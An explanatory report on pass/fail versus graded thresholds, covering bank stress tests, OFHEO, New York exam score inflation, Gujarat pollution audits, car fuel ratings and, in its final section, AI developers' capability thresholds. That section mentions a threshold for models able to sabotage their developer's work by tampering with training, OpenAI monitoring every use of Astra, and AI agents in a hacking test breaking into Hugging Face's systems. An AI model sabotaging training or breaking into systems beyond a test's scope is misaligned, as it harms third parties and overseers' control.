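Economists measure a price reaction by comparing a bank's shares with the rest of the market. Suppose Alder Bank's shares normally rise and fall in line with the market. If the market gains 1% on the day after the results and Alder loses 1%, Alder has an "abnormal return" of minus 2%. Economists make the same comparison for credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a borrower's default. Their price rises when investors think default has become more likely.

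### Did investors react to the verdict or the ratio?

*Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance* (Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues, 2020) measured these reactions for seven US and five European tests between 2010 and 2018.

| | Banks that passed | Banks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of share price reactions | 361 | 31 |
| Average abnormal return on shares | +0.50% | −1.74% |
| Average abnormal change in the price of default insurance | −0.52% | +0.83% |

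The figures for failing banks are only marginally significant, partly because so few banks failed.

These averages don't show whether the verdict itself affected the price. A bank that fails usually has a low capital ratio, and investors might have marked it down just as much after seeing only the ratio. Banks just above the pass mark would be more informative. A bank at 5.6% should do about as well as one at 9% if investors care only about the verdict, but nearly as badly as one at 5.4% if they care about the ratio.

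The US failures partly avoid this problem. Ten of the 16 were qualitative objections, which investors could not have worked out from a bank's capital ratio, so the verdict itself gave them new information. But an objection also restricted the bank's payouts, and shareholders may have been reacting to that.

Europe's 2016 and 2018 tests had no pass mark, so Ahnert and colleagues applied the old one of 5.5%. This added only one failure, Monte dei Paschi. Almost all the European failures in their data therefore come from years when supervisors officially announced which banks had failed.

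The US test of 2009, which reported each bank's shortfall in dollars, provides better evidence on this question. Peristiani and colleagues, cited by Georgoutsos and Moratis (2020) in *On the informative value of the EU-wide stress tests*, found that share prices reacted only to the part of a shortfall that investors had not expected. If so, investors already had a good idea of which banks were weak and learned mainly how weak they were, so a list of passes and failures would have given them less information.

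Ahnert and colleagues also tried to predict the verdicts from what was publicly known the day after supervisors announced a test. They used each bank's capital, its bad loans and its share price reaction to the announcement. Their model identified eight of ten failures in the data they used to build it, and six of eight in other data. In the first set, it also wrongly predicted that eight passing banks would fail. Half of its failure predictions there were therefore wrong, so investors could still learn something from the official results.

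### European markets without a pass mark

*The Certification Role of the EU-Wide Stress Testing Exercises* (Durrani, Ongena and Ponte Marques, 2022) covers the 2014 European stress test, which had a pass mark, and the 2016, 2018 and 2021 tests, which did not. It uses share prices for about 37 banks in each test. On average, a bank's abnormal return was 0.34 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point in its capital ratio at the end of the adverse scenario.

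The link between ratios and returns was weak the day before publication but much stronger the day after, when it was statistically significant across all four tests. Investors were therefore still distinguishing strong banks from weak ones after the pass mark was removed.

Durrani and colleagues also sorted the banks in each test into thirds. On average, returns fell by 0.80 percentage points for the weakest third and rose by 0.18 points for the strongest. The variance of returns, a measure of how much share prices jump around, rose by 19% for the weakest third and fell by 28% for the strongest. Little changed for the middle third. Since hardly any bank in the last three tests finished below 5.5%, most banks in the weakest third would have met the old pass mark.

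The ECB, which helps to run the tests, published the study, which calls their effect on prices a "certification role". But in three of the four tests no one certified the banks, so investors had to draw their own conclusions from the ratios.

*Do stress tests matter?* (Georgescu, Gross and colleagues, 2017) compared the last test that had a pass mark with the first that did not, and concluded that both gave investors new information. The prices of shares and credit default swaps both tended to react more strongly for banks that had done badly.

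Durrani, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2022), in *Does the disclosure of stress test results affect market behaviour?*, measured how far the shares of 43 euro-area banks moved in either direction after each test. The movements were large in 2014, when the test had a pass mark, and smaller in 2016 and 2018, when it didn't. They grew again in 2020 and 2021, still without a pass mark, so the earlier drop may not mean that the pass mark had made the results more informative.

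They attribute the rebound to uncertainty about banks, which leads investors to learn more from a test. The 2014 test came after a sovereign debt crisis and just before the ECB took over as supervisor, and the later tests came during the pandemic. Uncertainty fits the rebound better than the pass mark does. Share prices also move more in troubled times for reasons unrelated to stress tests, so some of the rebound may be noise.

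Georgoutsos and Moratis are more sceptical about the tests without a pass mark. In a study of 35 listed banks, they found very little effect on share prices in 2016 and a somewhat clearer effect in 2018, which came mostly from banks outside the euro area. Default swaps reacted in 2016 but not in 2018.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Georgoutsos and Moratis mainly tested whether the average reaction differed from zero. If strong banks gain 1% and weak banks lose 1%, the average is zero even though investors have learned a lot. The two researchers checked for this by measuring the size of each movement regardless of direction and still found no consistent effect, so gains and losses cancelling out can't be the whole explanation. Their results also depended on which statistical model they used to predict normal returns. The evidence that investors could still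 rank banks after 2014 is fairly good, but the effect is small enough that it can disappear under a different method.

They also cite earlier work that found no reaction to the European assessments in the prices of shares or credit default swaps, so an official verdict doesn't guarantee a visible reaction either.

### How banks' loss models changed between 2014 and 2016

Investors may have been reacting to results that banks had improved by changing their models. The EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country and type of loan. Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs, two Federal Reserve economists, used these to estimate how each bank's model projected losses from a recession in 2014. They then estimated what the 2014 model would have produced in 2016.

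Suppose a bank's 2014 figures imply that it loses 0.5% of its home loans for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. If unemployment rises by four points in the 2016 scenario, the old model predicts a loss of 2%. If the bank instead projects 1.6% and its loans are no safer than before, the 0.4-point difference comes from a change in the model. On €100 billion of loans, that change removes €400 million of projected losses.

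Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, found that the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario were also those whose model changes reduced losses most. These changes were larger at banks that relied more on their own models to set risk weights. The changes also explain differences in how markets responded to individual banks' results in 2016, so some of the price movements reflected changes in models rather than in loans.

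Niepmann and Stebunovs wrote in their VoxEU summary, *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, that some banks had made the test significantly less stringent by "manipulating the results". A conference version of their paper was milder and called the model changes "realistic". Banks do have honest reasons to update a model after two years, and supervisors had just reviewed how banks valued their loans.

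The method can also exaggerate the pattern, because outsiders can only estimate a bank's old model. If they overestimate the losses that model would have projected in 2016, the bank will seem to have avoided a big increase by changing its model. Such errors could create some of the pattern, but they are less likely to explain why the changes were larger at banks that relied more on their own models.

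These changes appeared in the first European test without a pass mark, so dropping the mark did not stop banks from wanting better scores. It might even have made matters worse. Niepmann and Stebunovs built on work by Philippon and colleagues, who had concluded that the 2011 and 2014 tests, which both had pass marks, were informative and unbiased. But Philippon and colleagues examined whether projected losses were biased in those years, not how banks' models had changed from one test to the next. A bank that expected the 2016 scenario to hurt it also had a reason to adjust its model with or without a pass mark.

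The study strengthens the case for publishing detailed results. If the EBA had published only a verdict, or only one capital ratio, for each bank, only supervisors could have detected the pattern.

### How banks rearranged their balance sheets

Banks can also change the assets that go into the test. *Gaming the test?*, by Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, uses confidential data from the 2021 and 2023 European tests to compare tested banks with similar untested banks. For example, if tested banks cut their risky assets by 3% before a test and the others cut theirs by 1%, the estimated effect of the test would be a cut of two percentage points.

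An ECB study found that banks adjusted their portfolios before stress tests to look more resilient. Central Banking's *ECB study finds banks window-dressing before stress tests* reports that the banks shifting risky assets were the lower-ranked ones. This gives some support to Quagliariello's argument that a published ranking turns the test into a beauty contest. It also suggests that the incentive varied between banks, since the weaker ones responded most. Without the same data for 2014, we can't tell whether a pass mark would have caused more or less window-dressing.

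A pass mark can also lead weak banks to raise capital, as it seems to have done in Europe in 2011. Ahnert and colleagues found that banks their model predicted would fail raised disproportionately more capital in the 180 days before the results, while those predicted to pass did not. The weakest banks would have needed capital eventually anyway, but the timing suggests the test mattered. Their sample covers both regions and includes tests with and without a pass mark.

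*An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks in the United States cut their dividends by more than untested banks did. A lower dividend helps a bank in the test and also leaves it with more capital, so the change is not just cosmetic. However, the tested banks were much larger and faced several other new rules in the same period.

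Another worry about graded requirements is that banks will all move into whichever assets do well in the test. Something like this was already happening under CCAR's pass/fail decisions. In *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, Bräuning and Fillat (2025) found that the largest US banks' portfolios had become more alike since 2012, as banks cut back on loans that lose more in the test. Each bank became more diversified, but the banking system became more concentrated.

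### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

The most famous failure of a stress test predates all of these. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from US lenders or guarantee them for other investors. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test.

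OFHEO took almost ten years to finish the rule. From 2002, it calculated every quarter how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of stress in the mortgage market, with interest rates either very high or very low. It then added 30% for other risks. Admirers called the test state of the art. Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors wrote in a paper published by Fannie Mae that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

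Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported more capital than their regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters that the test was in force, the last of which ended in June 2008. The government took control of both companies on 6 September 2008, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had built its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. During the housing crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted.

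The link between small down payments and defaults had changed most. In data from before 2000, a borrower who put down less than 10% was about four times as likely to default as one who put down at least 40%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in the more recent data was 16.

Frame and colleagues then calculated how much capital the test would have required if OFHEO had kept its model up to date. They compared the results with the 0.45% that the law required for guaranteed mortgages regardless of the stress test.

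| Model | When the requirement first exceeded 0.45% | Requirement when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original model | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Same model, re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated model with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

At the time of the takeover, the original model would have required about $0.5 billion of capital for $100 billion of guaranteed mortgages, while the best model would have required $3.7 billion.

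The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% from their peak in OFHEO's scenario and by almost 18% in reality. Worse, OFHEO assumed that prices would rise slightly for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are especially likely to default. With the real path of house prices, the original model would have given the warning three quarters earlier, the same improvement as re-estimating the model produced. With the real path and the best model, the requirement was already 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

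Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee a record fall in house prices, since most investors and rating agencies didn't foresee it either. They also found that the test covered only loans the companies already had, a weakness that neither a better model nor a harsher scenario would have fixed. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test at the end of 2005 could not have included them.

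### Was the format to blame?

The pass/fail format did very little to mislead readers. The test also produced a capital requirement in dollars, which readers could compare with each company's actual capital. In early 2008 both companies appeared to have much more capital than they needed, so a reader who ignored the verdict and studied the margin would have been misled just as badly, and perhaps reassured even more.

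The stress test also had almost no consequences. From 2003 to 2007, Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of its assets, while the ordinary legal minimum, which didn't depend on any scenario, ranged from 3% to 4.5%, so the ordinary minimum determined how much capital it had to hold. Fannie Mae's results were also based on incorrect accounts. After OFHEO made it correct them, they showed that its capital had been below the ordinary minimum in 2002 and 2003.

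The frozen model did much more harm, and OFHEO had reasons for freezing it. The law required the test to be specific enough for anyone with the data to apply it, which OFHEO took to mean publishing every equation and parameter in a formal rule. As its acting director told Congress in 1999, "The model can't be a black box." Any significant change would then have required another slow round of rule-making. Frame and colleagues think this openness turned the test into a compliance exercise and may have let the companies take risks that the model didn't capture.

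Politics made changes even harder. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget, and in 2005 a budget provision withheld its money until its director, who had been investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, was replaced. This pressure would probably have made OFHEO reluctant to adopt a tougher model under either format.

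This history supports Barr's warning that public comment could make the Federal Reserve's models rigid, but the Federal Reserve's situation differs from OFHEO's. The Federal Reserve chooses a new scenario every year, doesn't need Congress to approve its budget and will seek comment regularly. OFHEO could also have updated its parameters, and it made technical amendments to the rule in 2006. Somebody therefore has to keep the model current, whether or not it is public.

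### Why these data can't isolate the format

To measure the effect of a pass/fail verdict, we would want to compare banks with almost the same score. For 2014, we could check whether share prices reacted very differently to banks just below the 5.5% pass mark and banks just above it. For 2016, the same comparison should find no such difference, because 5.5% no longer had any official meaning. But we can't make the 2016 comparison, because no bank finished just below 5.5%. On the capital measure the EBA used for its 2014 mark, only Monte dei Paschi finished below 5.5% in 2016, and it was nearly eight points below.

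Even a clear jump in 2014 would not show the verdict's own effect, because banks below the mark also had a capital shortfall, and issuing new shares can reduce the value of existing ones. Durrani and colleagues suggest this as one reason share prices fall after bad results. Shareholders who found out about a private order to raise capital might react the same way.

The EBA also changed the list of banks, the scenario and the types of loss it counted between 2014 and 2016. The 2014 results came out together with a review of banks' loans, so investors were reacting to two sets of news. Banks also had more capital in later tests. In the adverse scenario of the 2025 test, the banks' combined CET1 ratio stayed above 11%, higher than in previous tests, even with stricter capital rules fully applied (EBA, 2025). So few banks are now near 5.5% that investors would learn very little if the EBA restored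 it as the pass mark.

The US reform of 2020 is no easier to study, because it coincided with the pandemic and changed how much capital different banks needed. A bank that cut its lending or built up capital that year could have been responding to the recession, the Federal Reserve's temporary limits on payouts, the bank's new capital requirement or the end of the pass/fail verdict.

The closest to a direct comparison comes from the British banks that took two stress tests in 2016: the EBA's, which had no pass mark, and the Bank of England's, which had a hurdle for each bank. But only a few banks took both, the scenarios differed, and investors had already seen the first set of results when the second came out.

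## Threshold tests outside banking

Too few banks score close to a pass mark to show whether the tester or the bank shifted results to get a pass. Schools, factories and carmakers produce many more results near a threshold, and economists have measured how often someone shifted them. For school exams in New York and pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, they also measured what happened when officials tried to stop the practice.

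### Exam scores just above 65

High school students in New York State take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. To earn a Regents diploma, a student needed at least 65 in each of five core subjects. The state was phasing out a lesser diploma that required only 55. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams, and in mathematics and science they had to re-mark any exam that scored between 60 and 64.

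*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, covers 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Scores just below the pass marks were strangely rare. Students were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history, according to Andrews (2016).

Some students really do earn a 65, so the spike alone doesn't show how many scores teachers raised. To estimate this, the researchers counted the exams at each score and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the scores near the pass mark. They then used the curve to estimate how many exams should have received those scores. Here is the comparison with invented numbers:

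| Score | Exams expected from the curve | Exams recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 64 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| 65 | 1,000 | 3,200 |

In this example, 2,200 exams are missing below the mark and 2,200 too many are at the mark, so teachers raised about 44% of the scores that should have fallen just short. In real data the two numbers differ slightly, and the researchers averaged them. They also allowed for how each exam was scored. On the English exam, one extra essay point typically added four points to the final score and could turn a 63 into a 67, so they looked for extra exams a little above 65 too.

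The real estimate was also 44%, which amounted to about 6% of all the exams.

Honest corrections during the second marking are unlikely to explain the clustering, because they would have lowered some scores and raised others well past the pass mark. In mathematics and science, almost all the extra exams were at exactly 55 or 65. A pass mark with serious consequences was not enough to produce the clustering. The city's tests for younger children also had important cutoffs, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no spike.

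Dee and colleagues ruled out the obvious motives for raising scores. Teachers had raised 60% of the scores just below the pass marks before the city and federal governments began judging schools by their exam results, and 42% afterwards. In an experiment that paid schools bonuses partly for good results, teachers raised 41% of these scores in schools that could earn the bonus and 44% in the others. The researchers concluded that teachers probably wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. For bank supervision, this suggests that a tester can be lenient without a bribe or any threat to its own position.

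There were also small signs of manipulation at 75 and 85. Some public colleges used these scores to decide who could take a course or receive credit for one, though neither was a pass mark for a diploma. Analysts similarly brought back the 5.5% mark for European banks in 2016. If readers of a graded result set their own cutoffs, graders may respond to those too.

### How New York stopped it

Newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011. That May, the state banned schools from marking exams a second time. In 2012, some of the city's schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the exams at central sites, and by June 2013 all of the city's schools had switched to this system. The table shows the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised.

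| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on second marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, with central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, with central marking everywhere | About zero | About zero |

The ban came soon after the newspaper reports, so some of the drop in 2011 may be due to teachers' fear of being caught. The evidence for central marking is stronger, because both groups of schools had faced the same publicity and the same ban. But nobody tried central marking without the ban, so it might not have worked as well alone.

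The pass mark stayed at 65 throughout. Officials almost eliminated the manipulation without changing how they reported the results.

The leniency had helped some students and harmed others. A raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. After the reforms, most students who narrowly failed retook the exam, and some did much better after more study. A fail can be useful if it leads to real improvement, as it may have for European banks that raised capital to pass in 2011.

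### Pollution readings just under the limit

Results can cluster at a pass mark without anyone cheating. A factory might clean up its emissions until it just meets the legal limit, or a regulator might set the limit at a level that most factories already meet. To tell these explanations apart, somebody has to measure the pollution again.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this in Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to choose and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

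The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did.

The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. The auditors' reports looked like graded results, but from many of the numbers the regulator could learn only that the auditor had passed the plant. Publishing a detailed score doesn't help if the tester decides the verdict first and makes up a score to match.

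### Four changes to the audits

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system:

- **Assignment.** Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- **Pay.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- **Checks.** Engineers re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
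- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. So auditors were still misreporting some readings, but much less than before. Across all pollutants, false reports that a plant met the limit fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered, not just the choice of auditors.

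The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them all together. Reported pollution jumped at the plants in the new system when the bonuses began, so the bonuses probably helped. The other parts also depended on each other. Without checks, for example, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and changed nothing.

The plants responded by polluting less, but almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Although the verdict was pass/fail, the plants responded mainly to the penalties, which were graded by the size of the violation.

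The graded penalties hadn't stopped auditors from reporting figures just below the limit. But an auditor who was inventing a reading had little reason to admit even a small violation, so this is weak evidence about how graded penalties affect honest measurement.

### Fuel-economy rules with steps

In New York and Gujarat, the person doing the test changed the result. The party being tested can also change the result, as *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found for carmakers. The paper studied the Gas Guzzler Tax, a US tax on inefficient cars, and the fuel-economy labels that new cars must carry. Both have "notches", points where a tiny improvement in a car's rating produces a sudden benefit.

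Suppose the tax on a car is $2,000 if its rating is below 20 miles per gallon and $1,500 if it is between 20 and 21. A company that sells 50,000 cars rated at 19.9 can cut the total tax by $25 million if it raises the rating to 20.0, but going on to 20.1 saves nothing more. A label that rounds to the nearest whole number creates similar jumps, since 19.5 and 20.4 both appear as 20.

Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers adjusted their ratings to land just on the better side of a notch. The theory of incentives at a pass mark predicts this behavior, though here there are several cutoffs instead of one. Splitting a pass into more grades can therefore create more cutoffs around which results can be manipulated. This seems to happen in schools too. Dee and colleagues cite research by Diamond and Persson that found Swedish teachers inflating scores around the cutoffs between grades.

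The ECB's four groups for setting Pillar 2 guidance have similar cutoffs between them. If the tax were fully graded, changing with every tenth of a mile per gallon, carmakers would have no reason to aim for a particular rating, though they would still want every rating to be as high as possible.

### A graded rating that carmakers inflated

The EU rates the carbon emissions of new cars with a laboratory test that produces a number, so carmakers have no pass/fail threshold to aim for. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compared the fuel economy of cars in the laboratory with their fuel economy on the road.

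The difference grew after the EU introduced its emissions policy and averaged more than 50% by the 2014 models, according to the Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, a summary of the same research. About 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was not real.

Suppose a car from before the policy used 7.0 litres per 100 kilometres in the laboratory and 8.2 on the road, and a later model uses 5.0 in the laboratory and 7.5 on the road. The laboratory test shows a saving of 2.0 litres, but the driver saves only 0.7, so 65% of the measured improvement does not occur on the road.

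Car emissions ratings are an imperfect example of a graded system, because carmakers had targets for the average emissions of the cars they sold, and some countries taxed cars in steps. But a lower rating for any car helped with the average, so carmakers had a reason to understate emissions for all their cars, not only those near a tax threshold. A graph of the ratings might show no suspicious spike even if every rating were too low, so the method used to catch New York's teachers could miss this kind of gaming. The researchers found it by comparing the ratings with real driving, and the pattern was similar across carmakers.

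Reynaert and Sallee also calculated that car buyers probably came out ahead. Gaming the test cost carmakers less than building more efficient cars, and lower prices more than made up for the misleading ratings. The extra emissions harmed everyone else. A bank's shareholders and borrowers might likewise benefit from an inflated stress-test result while depositors or taxpayers carried more of the risk, so we can't count on a bank's customers to complain.

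### Remedies that left the format alone

The reforms in New York and Gujarat changed the people and procedures behind the test:

| Reform | Who tests | Who pays the tester | Who checks | Format of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's ban on second marking | The same teachers | No change | Teachers no longer re-mark exams near the line | No change |
| New York's central marking | Teachers from other schools | No change | No change | No change |
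| Gujarat's new audits | An auditor picked at random | A central fund | Engineers re-measure 20% of readings | No change |

These results are good evidence that officials can keep a pass mark and still greatly reduce manipulation. They don't show whether a graded diploma would also have worked, because nobody tried one. It might have reduced the spike at 65, but teachers might then have raised scores more widely, as carmakers did with their ratings.

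One of the remedies was to end New York's second marking of exams. It was supposed to make scores more accurate, but it applied only to exams just below a pass mark, so teachers could correct mistaken fails but not mistaken passes. Appeals against the stress capital buffer have the same bias. Gujarat's engineers checked readings at random, which could reveal errors in both directions.

### How closely do these cases resemble bank supervision?

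Gujarat's original system is unlike the Federal Reserve's stress test, because a bank can't choose or dismiss whoever runs that test. It is closer to the parts of the European test in which banks calculate their own losses. In 2023 the EBA took over the projections of fee income, which was much like introducing central marking.

New York's teachers knew the students they were judging and had to deal with the consequences of failing them. Bank supervisors similarly work with the same banks for years and may sympathise with one that has narrowly failed. In New York, central marking helped by giving the exams to teachers from other schools. A supervisor could bring in a different team, but it couldn't make the largest banks anonymous, because anyone who knew the industry would recognise JPMorgan Chase from its accounts.

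The small number of banks also makes manipulation harder to detect statistically. The 2011 European results had a gap just below the pass mark, a little like New York's. But only 20 banks finished within a point of the mark, which is too few to estimate how many should have been on each side. A favour to a large bank, like the Federal Reserve's in 2018, is easier to notice, though, than one extra point on one of 1.6 million exams.

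Carmakers are probably the closest match for the banks. They are large, well-known companies that repeatedly face the same test and can design their products around it, much as banks did with macro hedges.

The biggest difference is that a stress test's result can't be checked by measurement. Engineers in Gujarat could return within days to measure the smoke again, and researchers could compare a car's rating with its fuel use on the road. A bank's losses in a hypothetical recession never happen, so a second team can check the data and run another model, but it can't observe the losses.

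## How AI developers and governments decide that a model has crossed a threshold

The companies that build the most capable AI models set their own thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the verdicts. This is like a bank choosing its own pass mark, running its own stress test and deciding what to do about the result. Since June 2026 the US government has also restricted some models, but it has told the public very little about how it judges them.

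### What the developers measure

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists four capability thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of these weapons, and the higher one if it can substitute for the few experts able to develop new kinds. The third threshold covers models that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work, for example by tampering with how later models are trained. The fourth, which comes closest to a numerical pass mark, covers models that automate research.

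Anthropic counts this fourth threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, so that one year brings two years of normal progress. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold gain, then doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly have caused much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

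OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. OpenAI also had low and medium levels until 2025, when it removed them because they played no part in its decisions.

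OpenAI and Anthropic set very different thresholds for AI self-improvement. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A company whose pace of progress had doubled would cross Anthropic's threshold but still be far from OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on early-warning tests, which should alert the company before a model reaches one of these levels, in time to prepare safeguards.

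At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior managers have the last word:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | In-house experts, with comments from other staff and usually from outsiders | An internal Safety Advisory Group, using test results |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy | The company's leadership |
| Who oversees them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees | A committee of the board |
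| What follows from "crossed" | Planned safeguards; a delay only in some circumstances | Safeguards before release or during development |

OpenAI and Anthropic both use judgment to reach a verdict, rather than calculating it from a score. OpenAI sets a level on each automated test that it treats as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold, but its advisers then weigh all the evidence and can ask for more. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will determine the verdict. These verdicts resemble the Federal Reserve's qualitative objections more than its quantitative ones, because an outsider with all the test scores still couldn't work out the verdict.

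### How "cannot rule out" became a verdict

Tests of dangerous abilities are imprecise and tend to underestimate the model. A tester who fails to get a model to do something may not have tried the right way, and someone else may find a better method after release. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, called for tests that left a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the danger level. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer, saying that the science of testing was too immature to determine how big it should be. Instead, it required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

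Suppose a developer tests how often novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help. It sets the threshold at a 50% success rate, and its estimates can be wrong by ten percentage points either way.

| Measured success rate | Plausible true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% to 40% | Ruled out |
| 45% | 35% to 55% | Cannot rule out |
| 65% | 55% to 75% | Crossed |

These three verdicts have only two consequences if the developer applies the same safeguards in the last two cases. In practice, the developer has then lowered the pass mark from 50% to 40%. A more precise test would raise it again. With an error of three points, the developer could rule out that the model that scored 45% had crossed the threshold.

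A developer that finds safeguards expensive has a good reason to improve its tests, but also an unhealthy incentive to be overconfident about their precision. A developer that already has the safeguards can skip much of the testing and simply apply them.

### Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the relevant weapons threshold. But the model knew too much about such weapons for Anthropic to rule this out, as it had for every previous model.

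The new safeguards included filters that block requests for help with such weapons and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic said it also turned on the safeguards early to simplify the release, because a model close to a threshold takes longer to judge.

A bank that failed CCAR lost a planned payout. For Anthropic, a verdict of "crossed" meant running filters that cost money and sometimes refuse innocent questions, but it could still launch the model. Insisting on a clear "not crossed" might have delayed the launch for more tests. Reaching the threshold without safeguards would have had more serious consequences. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's policy at the time committed it to pause in that case.

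Anthropic had made this outcome a little less likely eight days before the release by narrowing the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. The earlier standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal the model themselves.

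Anthropic says the danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. That may well be right. The timing is documented, but the suspicion that Anthropic relaxed the standard in order to meet it is an inference. Any pressure on the testers would have come from colleagues who wanted to launch the model. Anthropic's documents record no such pressure, though a company would be unlikely to publish it.

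### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology while saying that it had no definitive evidence the product had reached that level. The decision about Astra in August 2026 had larger consequences because it concerned the Critical threshold.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results.

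OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and that the stricter security caused great cost and delay.

The verdict was only part of the reason OpenAI gave for slowing down. It also cited an earlier incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the incident, and the two events overlapped.

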